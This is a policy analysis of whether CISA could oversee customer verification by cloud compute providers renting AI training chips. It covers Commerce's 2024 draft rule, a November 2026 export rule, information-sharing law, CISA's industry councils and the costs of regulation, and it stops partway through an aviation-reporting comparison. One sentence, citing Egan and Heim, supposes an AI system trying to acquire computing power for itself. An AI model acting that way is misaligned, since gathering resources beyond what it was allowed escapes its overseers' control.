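# CISA as an overseer of cloud compute customers: its voluntary partnerships, powers and capacity

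## What overseeing cloud customers involves, and what CISA is

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) that helps companies and federal agencies defend their networks. It relies mostly on voluntary cooperation and regulates very little. It publishes warnings, shares threat data and sends specialists to firms that ask for them. Since 2021 the US government has also tried, through a different department, to make cloud companies identify who is renting their machines, and the growth of AI has made that effort more important. Whether CISA could oversee it depends first on what oversight would involve.

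Cloud compute is computing power that a customer rents over a network instead of owning the machines. For AI, the most relevant kind is the large clusters of specialised chips on which developers train and run their models. The firms that rent out these clusters are called compute providers, and include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Those three held about two-thirds of a $180 billion market for rented servers, storage and similar infrastructure in early 2024, according to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024). Customer verification means establishing who a customer is, who owns it and whether the provider may serve it. Banks call this "know your customer" (KYC) and do it under laws against money laundering.

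### Why large orders are a checkpoint

Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI made a detailed early case for watching this rental market in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They note that training a leading model takes so many chips that the cost makes it impractical for most developers to build their own data centres. Most therefore rent, and only a few sellers can fill an order of that size.

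Those sellers already have the data to calculate how much computing a customer could have done. They bill by the chip-hour, and chip-hours multiplied by the speed of the chip give the total arithmetic the customer could have performed. Total arithmetic is the usual measure of a training run's size, and sellers can calculate it without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim estimated in 2023 that an order large enough to concern an overseer would involve thousands of chips, preferably in one place with fast connections between them, and cost tens of millions of dollars. Chips were scarce, so a buyer had to ask in advance and negotiate with a sales team rather than order through a web form. Egan and Heim expected most customers to be far below any sensible threshold and a few to be far above it, and they suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of the limit for anyone in between.

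A provider can also cut off a rental at any time, whereas a government cannot recall a chip after it is exported.

The scheme's weakness is that providers can see how much computing power customers use but learn little about what they use it for. Their contracts bar them from inspecting a customer's work, and some sell "confidential" computing that makes inspection technically impossible. Training a model and serving it to users both take a great deal of computing power, so providers can't tell from the size of a bill which one a customer is doing. Allison and Triolo expected providers to take customers' word for more sensitive facts, such as how they test a model for safety and whether anyone has broken into their systems. Providers would also miss some dangerous models because they need little computing power; Egan and Heim mention existing ones that raise concerns about biochemical weapons.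 The scheme wouldn't cover companies that train on their own machines, so Egan and Heim leave open extending it to in-house computing.

### How Commerce came to hold the field

The Commerce Department got the job because of concern about hackers renting American servers, which had little to do with AI. In 2020 the SolarWinds breach revealed that hackers with links to Russia had entered US government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules making US cloud companies verify their foreign account holders. Commerce asked for comments that September, but according to Allison and Triolo, the effort then stalled early in the Biden administration while the industry pushed back.

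The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, traces the second attempt to President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI in its announcement *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024). The order also required cloud companies to keep records when foreign customers train certain large models.

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) combined the two orders. Each US provider would have had to run a written customer identification programme. Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would have collected the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and internet addresses. It would also have collected the names of the customer's beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the customer or holds at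 least 25% of it. The provider would then have verified the customer's identity, with documents or by other means, and kept the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to do the same, and the American provider would have been answerable for them.

Providers would have had a separate duty to report training runs. Within 15 days of learning that a deal with a foreign customer could produce a large model that could be used for malicious hacking, a provider would have had to tell Commerce who the customer was, how many operations the run would take, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected the finished model from theft. Commerce could have required a provider to submit its written programme within ten days, requested audits, and barred named foreign persons or whole jurisdictions from opening accounts. Civil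 penalties were up to $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater, and wilful violators faced up to 20 years in prison.

The draft regulation gives CISA no role, and DHS appears in it only as a department to consult. The Secretary of Commerce would have consulted the Secretary of Homeland Security, among others, before exempting a provider that already had a good programme against abuse and before barring customers.

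By May 2026 Commerce had not finished the rule, and AGORA, a public archive of AI policy documents, still listed it as a proposal. Allison and Triolo, writing on the day comments closed in April 2024, had expected a final version by the end of that year and thought complaints were unlikely to derail it. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which removed the stated basis for the reports on training runs. The identity checks rest on a separate order that Trump himself issued in 2021.

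### The November 2026 rule

Commerce next turned to export controls, where BIS's own earlier guidance was an obstacle. In 2009, BIS had advised that providing computing capacity through the cloud fell outside the export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in a third country. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes a bill that would settle BIS's authority over such rentals. The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee.

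Without waiting for the Senate, BIS issued a rule in January 2026 that made some chip licences conditional on the recipient's own customer checks and required applicants to list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. In November it went much further with an interim final rule, a type of rule that binds at once and takes comments afterwards. Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to skip prior notice, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and comments are open until 19 January 2027.

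Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, describes how the rule works. It regulates rental indirectly, by requiring licences for the chips, which BIS plainly can control. Anyone who exports an advanced AI chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they know it will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, most importantly China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a figure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100, the standard training chip of 2023, rates just under 16,000, so the threshold is about 760 of them. The rule adds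 up capacity across data centres that work as one. It measures installed capacity, whereas Egan and Heim would count operations over time, so a data centre can stay under the threshold for years while a customer's total operations keep growing.

Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, adds that the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States. Commerce sees an unusual risk of diversion in these countries.

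Accounts differ on which data centres are covered. Johnson describes restrictions on data centres inside the embargoed countries, while Morrison Foerster and Stan describe a control on data centres anywhere that serve companies from those countries. The worldwide reading fits the purpose BIS (2026) announced, which was to stop companies getting round chip controls by renting in third countries.

In that announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, even though Commerce has the legal authority and issues the licences.

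Data centres now have to investigate who their customers are and who owns them, because a supplier needs this information to know whether it needs a licence. But the rule depends on where a customer or its parent has its headquarters, so an American, French or Indian company can rent any amount of computing power without triggering it. The 2024 proposal had the same gap for Americans, because once a provider had determined that a customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the rest of the rule no longer applied. Egan and Heim were concerned with public safety at home as well as with China, so their scheme would cover any customer above the threshold. In a footnote, they consider an AI system that tries to acquire computing power for itself, and they want providers to confirm that a legitimate legal entity is behind each account.

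A control that depends on exporting a chip, or on moving it around abroad, also seems to miss chips that never left the United States. If so, the November rule does not cover a Chinese company renting from a data centre in Virginia either, though the 2024 proposal was meant to cover that sort of customer.

### The five tasks

Together, the 2023 scheme, the 2024 draft and the 2026 rule show that an overseer would have to obtain information, understand the industry, compel records and punish refusal, write and update rules, and staff the work.

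Someone has to compare orders across providers, because an AI developer could split a training project among several of them and stay under the reporting threshold at each. Some bank customers did something similar when banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, splitting their money into smaller sums. Cloud providers are competitors, and antitrust law may restrict what they tell one another. Egan and Heim are somewhat reassured by a statement from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission that a well-designed scheme for sharing cyber threat data was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

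To make use of this information, officials need to know how a cluster's networking can suggest training rather than everyday use, how resellers pass on capacity, and when two data centres in practice operate as one. Egan and Heim warn that providers will know far more than a new regulator, and recommend that the regulator bring in outside experts to avoid adopting the industry's view of itself.

An overseer of cloud customers would need the power to demand records, impose fines, and order a provider to stop serving a customer, and providers would have to believe that it might use all three. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

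These rules also go out of date quickly. When Egan and Heim wrote, the computing power behind leading models was doubling every six to 12 months, which pushes more developers over a fixed threshold. Better algorithms have the opposite effect because they let developers build equally capable models with less computing power. The 2024 draft therefore left the technical definition of a reportable model to later notices from Commerce. This keeps the definition flexible only if Commerce can issue notices faster than the technology changes, and neither Commerce nor CISA has a record of writing rules quickly.

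The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which polices customer checks at banks, offers a rough comparison for staffing. Egan and Heim put its 2024 budget at $229 million, including money for 350 staff. A cloud scheme would deal with a handful of large providers and, at least at first, few customers above the threshold, so FinCEN's size is better read as an upper bound than as an estimate. Staff would be harder to find, though, because policing access to cloud compute, unlike policing money laundering, is not an established profession.

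Egan and Heim would give all this to a new unit in the Commerce Department with responsibility for AI regulatory policy. In discussing government capacity, they say the unit should draw on BIS, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), FinCEN, and the Departments of Defense and State, but they don't list CISA. This omission is weak evidence about CISA's fitness, because they don't argue against CISA, and Commerce and Treasury were the obvious places to look given that their model was banking and their main legal tool was export controls.

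### CISA's origin and mission

Congress created CISA in November 2018 by turning an existing DHS office, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, into a separate agency within the department. DHS lists CISA in its 2026 regulatory plan alongside components such as the Coast Guard and the Transportation Security Administration. The founding statute makes CISA's director responsible for leading the department's cybersecurity and infrastructure security programmes, helping to secure the networks of civilian federal offices, and coordinating a national effort to protect critical infrastructure. Critical infrastructure means systems whose loss would seriously harm US security, the economy, or public health or safety. The statute also tasks the agency with giving the owners of these systems analysis and technical help on request.

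Amazon, Microsoft and Google therefore already fall within CISA's remit, but as owners of systems that an attacker might break into. Verifying customers makes these companies answerable to the government for the people they let in, and CISA's founding statute gives it no duty to oversee them in that role. The two concerns overlap when a hacker rents an American server to attack an American network, which was the problem behind the 2021 order. CISA was then a little over two years old. The order may have gone to Commerce because the department already had a programme, dating from 2019, for blocking risky foreign technology deals under the same emergency-powers law. CISA could offer its contact with the companies, through partnership bodies that they join voluntarily.

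## How CISA works with companies by consent

Private companies own much of the infrastructure CISA is responsible for protecting, and CISA has no general right to look inside private networks. It therefore relies on companies to share information voluntarily. This section follows one piece of information from a company to the government and back to show how that sharing works and what it could offer an overseer of cloud customers.

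### From a suspicious server to a warning

Suppose a compute provider's security staff notice that a rented server is probing a water utility's control systems. They can see the server's internet address, the timing and pattern of its traffic, and the account that pays for it. They could close the account without telling anyone.

Before a company shares information with CISA, its security officers often have to persuade its lawyers. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* describes a tension between security officers, who need shared information to strengthen their defences, and company lawyers, who worry more about liability. The customer might sue over the disclosure, and sharing information with a rival provider might break antitrust law. A journalist might obtain the company's report to CISA under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the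 federal public-records law, or a regulator might treat it as an admission of poor security.

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to calm those fears. (The law shares the agency's initials but is separate and three years older.) It covers "cyber threat indicators", which are information needed to describe or identify threats such as hostile scanning, a software flaw or a way to bypass a security control, and the defensive measures companies use against them. Under the law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, a company that gives the government an indicator keeps its trade-secret protection and legal privileges, and officials must withhold the indicator from the public. Courts must promptly dismiss a lawsuit over sharing that followed the law's procedures. Companies may also exchange indicators with each other for cybersecurity purposes without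 breaking antitrust law.

Before sharing, a company has to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to the threat. The provider in the example could share details of the attacking account that help identify the attack, but it would have to leave out personal information about its other customers. CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024), from DHS and the Justice Department, explains what to send and how.

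The provider then sends its tip by email, web form or automated feed to a DHS channel that CISA runs. If it sends the tip electronically to another part of the government, it generally loses its protection from lawsuits, except in follow-up conversations or when a company is talking to its own regulator. Indicators that arrive through the automated feed go directly to a fixed group of departments, including Justice, Defense, Treasury and Commerce. So Commerce can already receive what cloud companies volunteer about hostile customers.

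In return, the provider can get other companies' indicators, CISA's alerts and, if it asks, technical help. CISA can also warn the utility. No one who receives a warning under the 2015 law has to act on it. The law also bars the government from making its warnings conditional on a company's own contributions, so a provider that never reports anything can still receive them. CISA may now offer less help than it did, since McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that the agency has scaled back its assistance to infrastructure operators.

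### What officials may do with the tip

Federal officials may use the tip "solely for" purposes the statute lists. They may use it for cybersecurity, to identify a threat and its source, and to deal with specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. They may also use it to protect children from serious threats and to pursue certain crimes, including computer fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. The list does not include violating export controls or failing to check who a customer is.

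The U.S. Code also bars government at every level from using a shared indicator "to regulate, including an enforcement action, the lawful activities of any non-Federal entity". The ban covers anything a company does to comply with mandatory standards.

In the water utility example, CISA could use the tip to find out who rented the server, and prosecutors could use it against a customer who had rented under a stolen identity. If the tip also revealed that the provider had never checked the customer's name, an overseer probably could not base a fine against the provider on it. The ban on regulating arguably would not apply, because a provider that has broken a verification rule is not engaged in "lawful activities", but the list of permitted purposes looks harder to overcome.

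The ban has an exception for agencies whose regulatory authority specifically concerns cybersecurity threats to information systems. These agencies may use shared indicators to inform how they write or carry out rules about those systems. Commerce's 2024 draft was partly a response to concern about hackers renting American servers, so an overseer might argue that tips about such hackers could inform such a rule. The argument would be much weaker for the November 2026 rule, which is an export control on chips.

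These limits apply to what the company volunteered. They don't affect any other legal duty to provide information, so an agency with its own power to demand the account records could still demand them from the provider, even if the provider had already sent a tip. An agency without that power would have only the tip, subject to all these limits.

The larger difficulty is that most of the information an overseer of cloud customers wants is not a cyber threat indicator. An unfamiliar company's order of several thousand chips for three months, for example, involves no attack. A provider that told CISA about the order could not count on the 2015 law to protect it from a lawsuit or to keep its report out of the public record. The law also leaves existing contracts in force, including any promise of confidentiality to the customer.

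The antitrust protection has the same limit. Providers could in principle compare orders to catch a developer that splits a training project across several of them. But the 2015 law says that nothing in it permits competitors to exchange "customer lists", and the antitrust agencies' reassurance about sharing threat data doesn't obviously extend to a list of who is renting how many chips.

### An older protection with the same catch

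Companies can also share information under the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program, which Congress created in 2002 in the act that set up DHS. The program covers information about critical infrastructure security when that information isn't normally public, such as a study of a power plant's weak points, so it protects much more than indicators of an attack. The company submits the material with a statement asking for protection, and CISA decides whether it qualifies. If it does, the government must not release it under FOIA. Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, as long as the company submitted it in good faith. A federal employee who leaks it can go to prison for up to a year.

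Under this scheme, a compute provider might describe its customer checks to CISA, on the grounds that weak checks let attackers in. CISA could use the description to help protect infrastructure, but generally could not pass it to Commerce as a basis for a penalty. As with the 2015 law, the government may still obtain the same facts independently by other legal means.

The scheme protects only voluntary submissions, which the statute defines as those an agency receives without using its legal power to compel them. If CISA gained the power to demand customer records and used it, the scheme would not protect the records it obtained, and Congress would have to protect them some other way.

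### A law that keeps running out

Congress set the 2015 law to expire after ten years and has not agreed on a long-term replacement. The law first lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November in the bill that reopened the federal government, but only until 30 January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It then lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February President Trump signed a funding bill that extended it to the end of September 2026 and made the extension retroactive to the original expiry date, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*. This restored protection for companies that had shared information during the gaps, although they could not have known at the time that it would be restored.

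The next extension was even shorter. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a temporary spending package moved the law's deadline to 11 December 2026. In early December, the law is still in force but will expire in less than a week unless Congress acts.

Hardly anyone in the dispute opposes sharing threat data. Top cyber officials in the Trump administration want a straightforward extension. Thirty-five business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for ten more years in a letter in early November, arguing that AI lets attackers exploit software flaws faster. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reports that the House version of the annual defence bill contains a ten-year extension but the Senate version does not. The main obstacle is Senator Rand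 Paul, chair of the Senate's homeland security committee. He will support a long extension only if it includes provisions to restrain CISA, whose past work on disinformation he regards as a threat to free speech. The Biden administration denied that this work limited speech and said it had ended.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a lapse could severely limit CISA's information sharing but would not take away its main statutory powers. Information that companies had already shared would stay protected, and PCII, which has no expiry date, would remain available for new submissions. But PCII is a poor substitute for an automated feed because each submission needs a request and a decision.

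Politics may matter more than legal detail for anyone considering a customer verification scheme that relies on voluntary information sharing. The legal protection that persuades company lawyers to cooperate has lapsed twice in 14 months, partly because of a dispute over CISA's conduct in an unrelated field.

### Councils, joint operations and pledges

For work that takes longer than sharing tips, such as agreeing on which risks deserve attention, the government sorts critical infrastructure into 16 sectors. Each has a sector coordinating council of companies and trade associations, and a matching council of government agencies. A sector risk management agency coordinates security work with the sector, usually without any power to regulate it. CISA fills that role for eight of the 16, including information technology.

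While the coordinating councils give advice, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA launched in August 2021, is meant for operations. Analysts from technology companies and federal agencies use it to compare findings during an attack and to write joint plans for responding to future ones. The large cloud companies were among its first members. Membership is voluntary and does not require members to disclose any particular information, so what the group learns about a cloud customer depends on what the provider's analysts choose to share.

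CISA has also asked companies to change how they build products. It launched its Secure by Design pledge in May 2024 with 68 software makers. They promised to make a good-faith effort to show measurable progress within a year on seven goals, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and fewer default passwords. The pledge is not legally binding. Each company chooses how to measure its progress and reports its own results.

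That design makes it hard to tell what the pledge changed. In November 2024, six months after the launch, Google Cloud announced that it would require multi-factor authentication for all users by the end of 2025, which fits the first goal. But Amazon had announced a similar requirement for its most powerful customer accounts in October 2023, before the pledge existed. Both companies had commercial reasons to do this, since break-ins are expensive and customers blame the provider. A pledge to verify customers would be a harder test, because a provider loses money when it turns away a large customer.

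CISA's leaders present the agency in the same cooperative terms. When CISA announced its new partnership structure in July 2026, acting director Nick Andersen called the agency the "national coordinator" for infrastructure security and promised partners that their needs would be met, according to HSToday's *CISA Announces New Advisory Council to Strengthen Partnerships and Secure Critical Infrastructure*. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* attributes the voluntary approach to CISA's limited regulatory mandate and its view of itself as the nation's risk adviser, not its manager.

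### The end of the advisory council

The coordinating councils needed an exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act to do their work. The act normally requires public notice, open meetings and a balanced membership when a federal agency sets up or uses a group of outsiders to give it collective advice, and companies won't discuss their weak points under those conditions. The Homeland Security Act lets the DHS secretary exempt advisory committees from these requirements, and in 2006 the department used this power to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The exemption in CISA's *CIPAC Charter* (2023) cites the sensitive nature of the council's subject matter.

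In September 2024 DHS renewed CIPAC for another two years. The following March the department's new secretary, Kristi Noem, abolished it. The administration gave little explanation beyond saying that CIPAC was not flexible enough, according to Smart Cities Dive. On a call with members on 14 March 2025, CISA said that it planned to "get the same authorities through some other name", according to Hogan Lovells' *CISA reevaluating its critical infrastructure public-private partnership*. CISA also said that the sector councils' own work would continue. The replacement for CIPAC came almost 16 months later.

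The sector councils survived, but they could no longer meet the government privately and give it an agreed view without triggering the advisory committee law, according to a former CISA employee in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. The former employee adds that the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative continued but did not replace the councils as a steady forum. Several industry representatives told reporters that their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive subjects with the government. The oil and gas sector stopped giving the government its cyber working group's findings until DHS restored legal protections, according to *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute.

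In May 2026, some companies formed an Alliance for Critical Infrastructure without the government. Its main aim is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis (Geller, 2026, *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*).

Most of the evidence about what stopped comes from industry groups that wanted CIPAC back, and nobody seems to have measured how much information CISA lost. The oil and gas example is still specific enough to be useful. A whole sector withdrew a regular source of information because meeting rules changed, and CISA had to wait for it to return.

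### How ANCHOR-CI works

DHS published the replacement on 1 July 2026. The Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI) is a framework that lets CISA set up four kinds of council. Sector councils continue the old arrangement. Cross-sector councils deal with threats that affect several sectors at once, and industry councils are for businesses that don't fit into one sector. Regional councils bring together companies and state and local officials. The framework lasts two years, and the secretary can renew it for further two-year terms.

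CIPAC's sector councils largely chose their own members. Under ANCHOR-CI, the CISA director approves members, can remove them, and can appoint others. Bob Kolasky, a former head of CISA's National Risk Management Center, told CyberScoop that this gives the agency authority over who takes part. He wanted consistent procedures so that membership would not depend on an administration's favour. FDD sees the change as an advantage because CISA can call people together faster, without waiting for an industry to agree on its representatives. Matt Hayden, a former DHS assistant secretary, makes a similar point in CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* and adds that the director can now place individual companies in existing sectors.

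Industry councils could suit cloud companies well. Kelly Rae Murray, who ran CISA's chemical security office, writes in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI* that cloud providers and data centre operators had not fit neatly into any of the old sectors. CISA could presumably create a council for compute providers and put customer verification on its agenda. The council would produce recommendations. A company that CISA appointed could decline the seat, or attend and reveal nothing about its customers.

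Accounts conflict on how well ANCHOR-CI protects the companies that do talk. FDD says that it preserves CIPAC's legal protections, but Smart Cities Dive reports that it leaves out the liability protections. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* makes the same complaint for the health sector, saying that CIPAC had let executives discuss incidents in groups without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The two sides may mean different things by protection. The DHS notice clearly keeps the exemption from the advisory committee law, which allows closed meetings but doesn't prevent lawsuits. It is hard to see how a departmental charter could have blocked lawsuits on its own, so some of the protection that companies remember may have come from the 2015 law or PCII. Either way, companies could be more guarded because their lawyers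 believe a protection is missing.

The exemption also doesn't cover FOIA, as the former CISA employee points out. A company that brings a document to a council has to rely on the 2015 law, PCII or one of FOIA's ordinary exemptions for business secrets to protect it.

CISA was still setting up the new structure in September 2026, according to *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026). The July notice left out many of the procedural rules in CIPAC's charter, and Murray expected them to appear in later bylaws. It is too early to say whether companies will speak as freely as they did before 2025.

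### What consent could get from compute providers

Voluntary sharing fits the problem behind the 2021 order fairly well. When a provider expels a hacker, it can send the hacker's addresses and methods to CISA and to rival providers, and the 2015 law protects it when it does. The rivals can then look for the same hacker among their own customers and new sign-ups. Providers have an interest in cooperating because hackers on their machines cause them trouble too.

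Providers have much less to share about a customer that wants computing power for AI and attacks nobody. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 800 H100s through a subsidiary, enough to take a data centre over the threshold in the November 2026 rule. It produces no threat indicator as long as it pays its bills and does nothing malicious. Finding it requires examining ownership records, which CISA's voluntary channels give the agency no right to see. Providers' engineers could still use a council to teach CISA much about how the industry works. That would help an overseer ask better questions, but it would still need the power to require answers.

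Voluntary cooperation works least well with the providers that matter most. A provider that suspects it should refuse a very large order stands to lose a lot of money by raising the matter. It can also decline to take part without penalty, because the 2015 law creates no liability for "choosing not to engage in the voluntary activities" it authorises. Even when the Bank Secrecy Act made reports compulsory, most banks neglected them while regulators left the law unenforced.

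CISA could not treat a provider's silence as a warning sign. Honest companies also keep quiet, because their lawyers are cautious, because the 2015 law has lapsed or is about to, or because they have seen nothing worth reporting. Without inspecting providers' records, CISA could not tell these companies from one that was hiding a customer.

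## Whether regulating would cost CISA that cooperation

Companies tell CISA about their weaknesses partly because CISA cannot punish them for those weaknesses. A security officer who finds an intruder can call the agency for help with little risk that the call will lead to a fine. If Congress let CISA fine compute providers that failed to verify their customers, the providers' lawyers, already wary of sharing, would have a new reason to advise waiting or saying as little as possible. CISA would gain records about customers but lose early warnings about attacks, including warnings it might have passed on to other companies. The agency would also struggle to measure the damage, because it would not know how many calls companies had decided not to make.

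### Who makes the argument

Jen Easterly, CISA's director from 2021 to early 2025, thought that even being seen as a regulator would damage the partnerships that made the agency effective. "I don't want CISA to be a regulator," she told Kern for *Cyber Agency Resists Regulator Role as Bills Aim to Expand Power* in late 2021, when Congress was debating bills to make companies report serious cyber incidents. Senator Rob Portman, a Republican sponsor of one of the bills, wanted companies to feel comfortable asking CISA for advice. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a telecommunications trade group, said fines would make the relationship more adversarial.

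Lawmakers of both parties have since used similar language. At a March 2023 hearing (House Committee on Homeland Security, *CISA 2025*, 2023), the Republican subcommittee chair, Andrew Garbarino, called CISA "an agency built on partnerships", and the senior Democrat, Eric Swalwell, wanted Congress to preserve the private sector's trust. In April 2026 Scott Algeier, who runs IT-ISAC, a threat-sharing group for technology companies, told the same subcommittee that top-down mandates would not solve the country's security problems. He also warned that compliance work can take staff away from defence, according to the group's summary of his testimony, *The Building Blocks of a Better CISA Partnership* (2026).

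Yet several of these people accepted some compulsion. Portman's bill required companies to report within 72 hours and let CISA subpoena those that did not. Mayer called the subpoena "the appropriate mechanism". Easterly asked for the power to fine companies, because she considered subpoenas too slow. At her confirmation hearing she had said that voluntary standards were "probably not getting the job done", according to PubKGroup's *Biden's Cyber-Director Nominees Testify at Senate Confirmation Hearing*. The 2021 dispute was therefore less about whether CISA could demand information than about penalties, which an overseer of cloud customers would also need.

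Rulemaking can also reduce candour before an agency fines anyone, because officials often restrict private conversations with industry while writing a binding rule. Schwartz (2025), testifying for the industry group Cybersecurity Coalition, complained that CISA had allowed almost no such conversations while drafting its incident-reporting rule.

### What the Chamber of Commerce objected to

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, opposed customer identification for different reasons. In April 2024 it asked the Commerce Department to drop or greatly narrow the identification requirement in its draft rule for cloud companies (Voci, 2024). It preferred programmes to deter abuse, based on security best practices that CISA, NIST and other agencies would develop with industry.

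The Chamber mainly argued that identity checks don't catch serious hackers, who can appear American by lying about who they are or stealing a real customer's login. It added that the checks would be expensive, especially for small providers, and would make European customers and regulators more suspicious of American clouds. It also cited the Stored Communications Act, which limits when providers can disclose customer records without legal process or the customer's consent.

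The Chamber's objections don't address whether companies would still confide in CISA. Its closest remark was that sharing threat information can expose small providers to liability. The Chamber was commenting on a Commerce rule and had no particular reason to discuss CISA as an enforcer, so its silence doesn't show that it would welcome CISA in that role. But its objections would apply whichever agency ran the checks, so moving the job away from CISA would not answer them.

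The Chamber was still open to a narrow reporting requirement for very large AI training runs. It suggested that providers report only foreign customers from specified countries who used, for example, 10^26 operations on export-controlled chips within three months. Providers would report only how much computing power the customer used and on what kind of equipment.

### The case for giving CISA powers

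Bryan Ware, who had led CISA's cybersecurity division, told Kern that the lack of penalties had weakened the partnership because CISA had too little credibility with companies. *CISA's Easterly cautious on new regulatory authority* (Mitchell, 2021) reports that Chris Krebs, Easterly's predecessor as director, thought limited requirements need not harm cooperation. Senator Angus King, a Maine independent, also saw no necessary conflict between the roles of partner and enforcer.

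Their better argument is that voluntary sharing gives CISA a flattering sample of the industry, because a company that shares freely probably has competent security staff and not much to hide. A legal duty also covers companies that would never volunteer anything. Congress can protect the information companies volunteer, as the 2015 information-sharing law partly does, while letting an overseer demand other records. CISA could also put the staff who help companies and the staff who enforce rules in separate offices and forbid them to exchange files.

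CISA has some experience of being both a regulator and a voluntary partner. Brian Harrell, a former assistant director, pointed out to Kern that the agency already regulated chemical plants under the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), though he called regulation "not their sweet-spot". The large cloud companies joined CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative while CISA was still inspecting those plants. This is only mildly reassuring, because the cloud companies were not the main targets of the inspections and had little reason to fear them.

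Evidence from environmental law suggests that enforcement can encourage disclosure. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and fix their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that organisations were more likely to report themselves if the agency had recently taken enforcement measures against them. Research published in 2006 found no such effect from inspections and enforcement under the same policy, so the question remains unsettled.

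### How aviation moved its reports to NASA

From 1968 to 1971, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can suspend a pilot's licence, tried to collect reports of near misses. It promised immunity to people who reported, then revoked the promise after about a year. Reports fell so sharply that the FAA abandoned the scheme, according to Eisenbraun's (1980) law review history, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*. Many in aviation also believed that the FAA had manipulated or left out data they had supplied.

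On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake at the same place. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but no channel existed for warning other airlines, as NASA's *ASRS* explains. In April 1975 the FAA opened a new reporting programme to fill that gap, and most aviation organisations opposed it.

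The FAA then asked NASA to run the programme as an "honest broker". NASA did research on human error and had no power to punish pilots. According to NASA's own account, the FAA quickly recognised that an enforcement agency would scare people off. But Eisenbraun writes that the FAA turned to NASA after failing to win people's trust by itself.

Since April 1976, pilots, controllers and others have sent their reports to NASA. Staff first look for reports of crimes and accidents, which they pass on with the reporter's name. For other reports, an analyst may phone the reporter for details before removing anything that could identify the people involved. The FAA may not ask NASA for identities, and NASA may not give them to the FAA. Under the original deal, the FAA also waived discipline for everyone involved in a reported incident, except in cases of crimes, accidents and serious misconduct.

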